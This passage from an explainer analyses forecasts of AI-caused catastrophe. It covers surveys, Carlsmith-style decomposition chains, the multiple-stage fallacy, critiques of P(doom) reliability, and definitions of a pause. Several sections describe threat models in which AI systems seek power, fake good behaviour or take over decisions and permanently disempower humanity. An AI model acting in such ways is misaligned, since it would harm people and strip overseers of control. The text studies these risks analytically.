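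The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about these smaller disasters, although in 2022 superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about the largest ones. Superforecasters' scepticism about extinction therefore doesn't seem to come from a belief that AI is harmless. The death of a tenth of humanity would mean over 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the 50 that would count as a harm event.

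### What the scenarios add

Anna and Ben, in the earlier example, had the same P(doom) for very different reasons. Asking about each scenario separately brings out such differences, and it also lets readers supply their own view of how fast AI will advance. If progress must be either slow or rapid, leaving out anything in between, the panel's medians for 2100 combine like this:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × 10% + P(slow) × 2%

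A reader who thinks rapid progress is 25% likely gets 4%, and one who thinks it's 75% likely gets 8%. These results are rough, because the median of the experts' overall estimates may differ from a weighted average of their medians for each scenario. But the method helps readers who trust the panel's estimates of danger more than its forecasts of speed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Someone who believes the leaders can still use the experts' 10% estimate for rapid progress. Readers can also change the weights as 2030 approaches and it becomes clearer which scenario is coming true, without waiting for a new survey.

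The panel's answers may not work as weights for the scenarios, because they are not necessarily probabilities. In an early round, the institute asked experts to predict what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario best matched reality. It first reported the answers as probabilities, then corrected the wording after readers objected. An expert might answer 25% because they are sure that a quarter of the panel will choose that scenario, or because they see a 25% chance that everyone will. Only the second answer is close to a probability of the scenario.

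The difference between 2% and 10% doesn't measure how much a deliberate slowdown would help, either. Experts who imagine slow progress may be picturing a world where the technology turned out to be difficult. A world where governments held back technology that worked would have different dangers, such as secret projects. Progress could also be slow until 2030 and rapid in 2040, so some of the 2% presumably comes from AI that arrives late.

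A median also doesn't show how unsure people are. Murphy and colleagues found that, across the panel's earlier questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Comparing the panel with other estimates

The median of 5% in AI Impacts' survey lies between the panel's 2% and 10%, so the two groups might seem to agree. But the survey was about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the panel's question was about how many people die. A future can count as one of these without being the other:

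| Possible future | Panel's catastrophe | AI Impacts' outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems cause a famine that kills 15% of people in two years, and humanity recovers | Yes | No |
| AI systems take permanent control but kill few people | No | Yes |
| AI systems kill everyone within a year | Yes | Yes |

Someone who mainly fears the famine should give a higher probability on the panel's question than on the survey's, while someone who mainly fears a bloodless takeover should give a lower one. The main survey question also had no deadline and included no assumption about the speed of progress. Because of these differences, no simple adjustment can convert one figure into the other.

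Hubinger's estimate can be compared with the panel's. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction by about 2036 at more than 10%. Extinction that soon would almost certainly mean that more than 10% of people died within some five-year period, so the estimate implies at least as high a chance of the panel's catastrophe by 2050. The median expert gave that catastrophe a 5% chance, even assuming rapid progress, so Hubinger is more worried than the typical member of the panel.

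The 2022 tournament used nearly the same definition of catastrophe as the panel. Its AI experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 without assuming any particular speed of progress, which is higher than the panel's median for either scenario. The panel's figures are lower even though AI had advanced enormously in between, most likely because the institute asked different people. The panel includes many economists and policy researchers, while the tournament's 30 or so AI experts had volunteered for months of debate about catastrophic risks.

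## Can P(doom) be calculated from a chain of steps?

Most people in these surveys and panels gave one figure for a long and complicated story. *Decomposition* is an alternative: split the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Suppose a town floods only if heavy rain falls (30%), the river then bursts its banks (20%) and the pumps then fail (50%). Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of a flood. The 50% has to be how often the pumps fail once the river has burst its banks, not on an ordinary day. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so any error comes from the figures people put in or the routes to the outcome they leave out.

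### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain for AI is by Joseph Carlsmith, who made the first version of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) public in April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. They would also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. He gave these probabilities, each assuming the steps before it:

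1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways, doing more than $1 trillion of damage in total: 65%.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%.
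6. That will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%

Carlsmith gave two of the steps only 40% each. On the difficulty of alignment, he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that a system would need a fairly specific set of motives to fake good behaviour. On disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of losing control of the world.

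Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six steps. In May 2022 he added a note raising his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Adding ten percentage points to each of his original figures (or five to the 95%, which can't pass 100%) more than doubles the total, to 12.7%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step deserves 40% or 50%, yet shifts of that size in either direction can change the total eightfold. When Carlsmith tried low and high values himself, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%. His best guess also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

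Eli Lifland, a forecaster, put his own figures into the same chain in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters about the same steps, and Carlsmith reports their final medians from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Step | Carlsmith | Lifland | Superforecasters |
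|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |

Decomposition is most useful for showing where forecasters disagree. Lifland's total is about six times Carlsmith's, and most of the difference comes from the alignment and disempowerment steps. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith that advanced AI systems would arrive and be hard to align. They were far less worried about what would happen next, probably because they expected people to contain the damage.

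They also put only a 40% chance on permanent disempowerment being an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that as largely an ethical question, and a good record of forecasting elections doesn't make someone an authority on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly for the chance that all six steps would happen, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their median estimates for the individual steps. Some of this gap may not reflect inconsistent forecasts, since the median of several people's products needn't equal the product of their medians. But critics of long chains would also predict a gap in this direction.

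Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, illustrates the problem with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave each of them 50%, which makes about 2% overall. Once Trump had survived four, the same figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky blames three mistakes that people commonly make with such chains:

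- They don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier steps happening.
- They forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid very high probabilities, which feel overconfident, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely.

The last of these is easy to check. Someone who gives every step an 80% probability gets an overall probability of 33% from five steps, 11% from ten and about 1% from twenty.

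The failure to update is harder to notice. Suppose Omar thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. Each of six steps towards doom has an 80% chance of happening if AI is dangerous and a 20% chance if it's safe. Omar should give any one step on its own a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the chance that all six happen is 26.2% if AI is dangerous and almost zero if it's safe, which averages to 13.1%.

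Omar would have got this right if he had treated each completed step as evidence that AI is dangerous. His figures should then have been roughly 50%, 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%. That adjustment is hard to make when the steps are only imagined, because nothing has actually happened to surprise him.

The same problem can also affect a more sophisticated calculation. People sometimes enter a range for each step instead of a single figure and have a computer try thousands of combinations. This shows how uncertain the total is, but it doesn't correct the average. If the program picks 20% or 80% separately for each of Omar's steps, the average product is still 1.6%. The median is only 0.4%, because a few combinations with high figures for nearly every step pull up the average. To get 13.1%, the program has to make all six figures high or all six low. Carlsmith tried this kind of sampling and found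 that it somewhat narrowed his range of 1% to 40%, but he warned that it missed some of the connections between steps.

### Long stories really are less likely

Multiplying can still be useful. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance of reviving frozen bodies Yudkowsky had called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each of his figures had assumed the earlier steps had happened. He conceded that it is hard to adjust fully to a surprise one has only imagined. But businesses routinely use the method to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and he says it works much better for them than guessing the total. It also protects people from the *planning fallacy*, the habit of expecting a plan to go smoothly because they haven't considered each thing that could go wrong.

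Carlsmith makes a similar defence in his replies to Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, he thinks you should break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. Choosing steps that match the real structure of the problem takes skill. If one hidden fact, such as Trump being an unusually good campaigner, affects several steps, Carlsmith would make that fact a step of its own.

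The number of steps also matters less than the probabilities people assign to them. Carlsmith's three-step version of his argument still comes to about 5%, though he deliberately kept it consistent with the longer one. Soares assigned the same three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

The 2.6% for misaligned AI in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* came from a chain of five steps. Its author, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, knew about the fallacy and tried to avoid it. His figures were:

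- 90% that someone builds superintelligent agents.
- 30% that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned.
- 30% that better alignment methods then fail.
- 40% that no near-disaster leads people to shut the systems down.
- 80% that the systems can then kill or disempower everyone.

An alignment researcher objects in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that people can tell themselves they are assuming the earlier steps without actually doing so. The two alignment figures do look suspicious, because if ordinary training has failed, alignment is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and every other method is less likely to work too. Raising the second figure from 30% to 60% would double the total to 5.2%. The chain also includes a 60% chance that a near-disaster would lead to a worldwide ban, which is a kind of P(pause). Without that step, the original total would be 6.5%.

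### Listing everything that must go right

Chains can exaggerate risk just as easily. The same researcher imagines someone who argues that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. A 99% chance of surviving each year, which sounds cautiously optimistic, implies a 63% chance of doom within the century.

Soares argues that survival, rather than doom, is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so people should also write out the chain of steps for survival. Suppose Priya lists five things that must happen for AI to cause doom and gives each a 70% chance, which makes her chance of doom 17%. If she then lists five things that must go right for humanity to survive and gives each of those 70% too, her chance of survival is 17% and her chance of doom is 83%. The two estimates of doom can't both be right, so she must have listed steps that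 aren't necessary or given some steps too low a probability.

Carlsmith replies to Soares that nobody can be certain every item on a survival list is necessary. Humanity might survive even if powerful AI came soon, and a mediocre research effort might be enough if alignment turned out to be easy. This is a good objection to treating the survival chain as the correct one, but it also applies to chains for doom.

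Lifland recommends thinking about survival in terms of "win conditions", a board-game term for positions from which a player can be fairly sure of winning. For AI, this would be a state in which no developer anywhere is likely to release a dangerous system. Thinking this way makes it harder to forget how many developers there may be. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of them will is 64%. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters but thought "winning" was too broad a target for his report, because people could also fail to win through misuse of AI or disasters unrelated to AI.

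*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many routes to doom can make the total estimate too high. People who are reluctant to give a far-fetched route a probability as low as 0.1% may give it 5%. Ten such routes add up to 50% if no two can happen together, or about 40% if they are independent. If the true probability of each was 0.1%, the total should have been about 1%.

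### Alexander's "additional 30%"

The blogger Scott Alexander published staged estimates in *My AI Opinions* in June 2026. He considers a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs past this point will want to eliminate humans. His estimate would be 50% if companies did only the safety work that normal business incentives encourage.

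If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees "an additional 30% chance" that they permanently curtail human potential in some other way. They might be partly misaligned or serve a regime with abhorrent values, for example. He also includes disasters on the way to superintelligence, such as a nuclear war. There are two ways to read "additional":

30% of the remaining cases: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%

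30 percentage points: 0.20 + 0.30 = 50%

The sentence begins with "if", so 44% is the more natural reading. On the other reading, the chance of permanent loss if humanity isn't eliminated would have to be 37.5%. Both totals assume that AI reaches the point of no return, so someone who thinks this is only 50% likely by a certain date would halve them to get a forecast for that date.

Alexander gives neither total. Later in the post he puts his p(doom) at 20%, which he kept even after deciding that a pause was a realistic option. He evidently uses the term only for AI eliminating humanity, not for the other permanent losses, so treating his 20% as an estimate of existential risk would leave out more than half of the risk he describes. But reporting 50% would attribute to him a number that he never gave and that depends on the less natural reading of one word.

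### Eleven claims and three discounts

In June 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated P(doom) by working through 11 claims, any one of which, if true, would supposedly stop the argument for doom. The writer gave a 15% chance that general AI won't arrive by 2040, a 30% chance that intelligence brings moral goodness, and a 20% chance that people can align superintelligence. The writer gave no usable probability for two of the claims.

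Multiplying the chances that the other nine claims are false gives 3.7%. The writer's flowchart gave 30.6%, presumably because it allowed for more than one route to doom. For example, one of the claims is that people will live in peace once they have aligned superintelligence. If they never align it, they can be doomed even if that claim is true.

The published answer was nevertheless 2.76%, because the writer then applied three discounts. The writer multiplied the estimate by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave low estimates, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed calm. Together the discounts cut the estimate by 91%, so they lowered the answer much more than the 11 claims did.

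The arithmetic is also wrong. The writer calls the discounts Bayes factors but multiplies the probability by them, when Bayes factors should multiply the odds. A probability of 30.6% is odds of about 0.44. Multiplying those odds by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6 gives about 0.04, which is a probability of 3.8%.

The larger problem is that the discounts overlap, much as the steps in a chain can. Superforecasters' estimates are probably low partly because they already know that earlier prophecies of doom failed, so the writer counted some of the same evidence twice. The superforecasters' figure also came from the deliberately sceptical side of the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Without the superforecaster discount, the answer would be about 17%. The discount for developers' calm is also harder to justify now that Hubinger and others inside the labs openly say that AI could kill everyone.

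### A chain with two endings

A more compact model comes from Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, who use it to study how much society should pay for safety. It has four probabilities, each assuming the relevant earlier events:

- p₁: AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂: It takes over the most important decisions.
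- p₃: Its goals are misaligned with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄: Its goals are good at first, but it can't correct them when circumstances change.

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The formula adds two separate routes to doom, so it avoids one of the mistakes Yudkowsky describes. With every probability at 50%, the result is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. An AI takeover isn't necessarily doom in this model, because a well-aligned and correctable AI could run the world to people's benefit. But the model assumes that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover, and it leaves out misuse and accidents.

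Growiec and Prettner show that their formula can reproduce estimates ranging from Yann LeCun's to Yudkowsky's. They chose the inputs to match those estimates, and they warn against attributing the inputs to the people concerned. The exercise therefore doesn't support any of the estimates, since adjusting the four inputs can produce almost any result.

As with Anna and Ben, very different inputs can give almost the same total. Setting p₁ at 100%, p₂ and p₃ at 30% and p₄ at 50% gives 19.5%, nearly the same as setting all four to 50%. But if AI that can do every valuable job arrives, someone who gave every step 50% should double their P(doom) to 37.5%, while someone who was already sure it would arrive should stay at 19.5%.

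## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

A model that can reproduce anyone's P(doom) gives a government no reason to prefer one estimate to another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of them. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they don't mind people using such forecasts in research or private decisions. But they argue that a government has to justify restrictions to the people it restricts. They think people have forgotten to ask for evidence when the subject is AI, though everyone would ask for it if two academics announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years.

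### No record, theory or feedback

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers form a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the new one closely enough to guide the estimate. Choosing the class always takes judgment, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

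Counting the deaths AI has already caused doesn't help much either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few for a reliable trend. Any trend would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

A good theory can sometimes make up for the lack of a record of past events. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. They can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, finds that researchers have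 developed increasingly sophisticated disaster scenarios but have few methods for putting probabilities on them.

Forecasters therefore rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. In one scenario, AI accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

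People might still trust a forecaster who has been right before. *Calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, is easy to check for forecasts of 30% or 70% but much harder for tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, confidently telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

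Those totals make the problem look worse than it is. If both forecasters answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, because luck would affect them both in the same way. A test that used only rare events would need far fewer questions. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% had been right, there would have been only a 5% chance of seeing none. A few hundred suitable questions are therefore enough to detect a forecaster who greatly exaggerates small risks. But doing well on those questions would be a reason to trust someone's AI forecasts only if some of the questions resembled extinction by AI, which brings back the reference-class problem.

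Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people often go into AI research believing that AI can change the world, and because in some circles a high P(doom) shows commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, since they think the people who want restrictions have to prove their case. That may be a sound political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. Estimates could also be too low because people whose income depends on AI have a motive to think it safe.

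### The critics of 2026

Hubinger's post brought these objections to a much larger audience. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argued that the number gets its authority from the speaker's reputation, and that averaging many baseless numbers produces another baseless number. She also thinks talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Her examples include scammers who used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. Such scams may deserve coverage, but they have no bearing on whether Hubinger's estimate is right.

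Shendruk's article also shows how repetition can distort these figures. She correctly quoted Hubinger as saying "within the next decade", but a few lines later she described a greater than 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity by 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) had the same deadline in its headline five days later. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10% chance by September 2036 would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. Both writers may have taken the date from Coxon's resignation post.

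In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what the forecasts are for. People sometimes make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to improve their reputation, and these needn't help anyone make a decision. Even an accurate forecast may not help. Harford retells a story about planners at a big maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether that demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and games consoles. Their forecast could have been perfect and still left the company unprepared.

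A single P(doom) has the same weakness, because readers can't tell from it whether to prepare for a rogue system, a war or a slow loss of control. That is a good reason to give more than the number, but a weaker reason to leave it out. People can describe several futures and estimate how likely each one is, as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel did for two speeds of AI progress.

### Deciding without a number

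Governments have to decide what to do about AI whether or not anyone gives them a probability. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. On costs alone, the rule is worth having if the chance without it is above 0.2%, because halving a 0.2% chance of losing $10 trillion saves $10 billion on average. A minister who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%.

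Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the minister may have no view about the risk and may simply refuse to impose costs that nobody can justify. That position is coherent, but it leaves the country with the same protection it would have if the minister thought the risk was low. A risk-modelling researcher, commenting on the blog of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, suggests working out the thresholds first, since P(doom) matters only as it relates to specific decisions. In the example, people need only decide whether the risk is above 0.2%, not whether it is 2% or 20%.

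Words are a poor substitute for numbers here. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to show how differently people interpret the same figure, and say they would reserve the label for a number about a thousand times lower. But the example supports giving numbers at least as well. If Khan had used only the label, listeners could have thought she meant anything from 0.015% to 15%. Harford makes a related point about experts who warn that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis, a warning too vague to hold them to.

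People in other fields put probabilities on events that have never happened. Tetlock, who helped run the 2022 tournament, gives the example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had done that as of 2015, but forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core by drawing an *event tree*, a diagram of what might go wrong at each stage, and putting a probability on every branch.

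According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), risk scientists often suggest using subjective probabilities when counting past cases isn't enough. They advise comparing these probabilities with something familiar, such as coins or dice. For instance, a 10% chance is slightly less than the chance of flipping three heads in a row.

These precedents show that a probability can be meaningful without identical past cases, but not that estimates for AI are equally good. Engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, and negotiations fail often, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence.

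Some arguments for caution need only rough probabilities. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) says that people who confidently dismiss the risk must think either that it is negligible or that a non-negligible risk can be ignored, and he finds both views unreasonable. His argument requires only a 1% chance that within a decade people will develop technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. That 1% isn't a P(doom), because humanity might well survive.

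Narayanan and Kapoor worry that, with billions of lives at stake, such reasoning can make even a 1% risk of catastrophe seem to justify stopping AI development, which they think would be very unwise on so little evidence. Chappell draws a milder conclusion, calling for urgent research and investment in precautions. A rough lower bound is a much better basis for funding research than for a worldwide halt, because research costs little if the fear turns out to be mistaken.

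### How one outsider approached the question

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (October 2026) described his attempt to form a view. Immediately after winning a Fields Medal, his colleague Jacob Tsimerman had announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman then founded an institute for mathematicians working on the subject and asked Gowers to join its advisory panel. Gowers agreed, although he was less worried than Tsimerman and didn't consider himself an expert. He was unsure how worried to be, and with so much at stake he wanted as many people as possible to think about it.

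Gowers had been avoiding the subject. He wondered how he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it. In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which Gowers's main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now counts his objections from that time as "layer-1" arguments, the ones that occur to people first and that others replied to long ago. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day, and it helped him organise his thoughts.

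He ends up taking the risk more seriously than before, because he found that his reasons for dismissing it had standard answers. He doesn't try to persuade readers of any particular view, because he is "far too uncertain". This seems a sensible way to respond to the arguments without pretending to have measured anything, but an argument can survive the obvious objections and still be wrong.

Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If he means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the answer is about 800,000. Either figure depends on how much mathematicians would reduce the risk, which is at least as hard to estimate as P(doom) itself.

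### What happened to the 2022 forecasts

Some of the tournament's forecasts can now be checked. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants seriously underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
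|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants weren't pessimistic about all technology, since they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The experts made the larger mistake on this question. Their median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

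Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the medians didn't clearly beat the rule that assumed trends would continue.

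Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who trusts these estimates at all to prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts'. The review does not support that preference, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had also suggested that forecasters concentrate on AI milestones, where they can build up a record, but that record is poor so far.

The experts' better forecasts on AI are modest evidence that they understood AI progress better than the superforecasters did. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, since the two groups disagreed more about what advanced AI would do to the world. On any single question in the table, the experts' probability was only two to four times the superforecasters'. All four outcomes reflect the same surprise, that AI systems improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than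 to four. The experts' forecasts would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did only if the outcomes were independent.

The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. However, the tournament was a weak test of such a link. Nearly all the participants were good forecasters with similar scores, which makes any effect of skill hard to detect, and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

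The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts thought this 9% likely and the superforecasters 1%.

Harford describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger disasters from the smaller ones, though a forecaster who is good at predicting accidents won't necessarily be good at predicting a takeover.

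### Giving a range instead of a point

An *imprecise credence* is a range of probabilities instead of a single one. For example, someone might think the evidence fits anything from 1% to 20% and see no good reason to pick one number in that range. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) traces interval probabilities back to the economist John Maynard Keynes in 1921. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of related methods, defends imprecision as "an honest effort to faithfully capture all of what's uncertain". Karnofsky's range of 10% to 90% makes more sense as an imprecise credence.

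A person whose credence is a range can settle some decisions but not others. If the range is 1% to 20%, the rule that is worth having above 0.2% is justified, because the whole range is above that threshold. But the range doesn't settle whether to adopt a more burdensome measure that is worth having only above 10%. To decide that, the person also needs a principle about how cautious to be, such as acting on the top of the range to be safe, or on the bottom to avoid needless burdens.

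Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that because the risk could also be high, the policies should do more good than harm in that case too. The reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk when the risk is so uncertain. Their essay leaves that argument for later.

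New evidence can widen a range of probabilities. If a discovery triples the odds of doom, a range of 1% to 20% becomes about 3% to 43%. Someone who starts with a range of 0% to 100% can never narrow it by updating in this way, because no evidence moves either end.

Defenders of single numbers say that people should average over their own uncertainty, as they might average several experts' estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor note that scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting this mean, whereas the median may be closer to what we intuitively call their belief. But the mean is the right figure for decisions about expected deaths, because the highest probabilities contribute most of the expected deaths. People who prefer ranges answer that they have no grounds for weighting the numbers in a range, and that an average hides this.

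### Which uses hold up

These probabilities are most reliable when one person compares them using a single definition. Someone whose estimates are all three times too high can still be right that rapid AI progress is five times as dangerous as slow progress. Growiec and Prettner use their model in roughly this way, comparing illustrative scenarios without predicting which is true.

Changes in one person's estimate can be informative too, if they are large and the outcome and deadline stay the same. A rise from 2% to 50% in Christiano's estimate would be worth asking about, but a rise from 20% to 25% would mean very little because his answers vary so much from day to day.

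An estimate can also show that a decision doesn't depend on the exact risk. The Irish Times asked in a headline whether someone facing a 10% chance of extinction should still invest in a pension. Most people probably should, whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 20%, because they will most likely survive and need the money.

The evidence doesn't support using these probabilities in ways that require them to be accurate. A regulator can't sensibly ban AI systems whose chance of causing extinction is above 1% and allow those at 0.9%, because nobody can measure the difference. Nor can a government sensibly choose between two treaties because one expert's P(doom) is two points lower under the first. No one's record of forecasting other things yet justifies believing their P(doom) without an explanation.

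## What counts as a pause, and how likely do forecasters think one is?

Forecasts of a pause can be checked whether or not one happens, unlike forecasts of extinction, but people first have to agree on what counts as a pause, and so far they don't. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, called this a delay, while StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called it a pause. The news came in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says he wants companies and governments to slow it down instead.

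### What a definition has to settle

A definition of a pause has to specify who must stop, what they must stop doing, and for how long. It also has to cover what starts and ends the pause, and whether an agreement still counts if somebody breaks it after a month.

The effect of a pause can depend heavily on which work stops, as Anthropic's delay shows. The company postponed *pretraining*, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text, but it can still refine the models it already has. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some new models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice.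 Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay changed, because they don't know what Anthropic would otherwise have done in those weeks.

Some proposals would start a pause on a fixed date, and others would start one when something goes wrong. In *Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Each time a model fails these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers pause related work. They resume only once they have adequate safety precautions. This could produce several pauses a year, each limited to one kind of work. Someone who expected developers to adopt the scheme might therefore be almost certain of "a pause" without expecting the race to superintelligence to slow down much.

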